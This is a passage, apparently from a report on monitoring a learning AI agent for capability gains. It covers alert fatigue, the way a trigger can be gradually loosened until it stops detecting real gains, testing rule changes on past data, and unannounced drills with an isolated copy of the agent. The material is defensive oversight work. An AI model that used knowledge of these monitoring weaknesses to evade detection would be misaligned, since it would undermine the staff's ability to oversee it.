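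Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. With three alarms a year, 14% of them real, there is a 41% chance that every alarm in the first two years is false. O'Brien and colleagues call this problem alert fatigue and recommend adjusting the monitoring rules after false alarms. That is sensible, but if staff loosen a rule after every false alarm and never tighten one, the trigger will gradually stop detecting real gains. Before accepting a change, the developer should test the new rule on records from past periods when capability rose.

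Drills would help too. The developer could teach an isolated copy of the agent a new security skill, feed the copy's signals into the monitoring system without telling the staff on duty, and time how long they take to pause learning and order a test.
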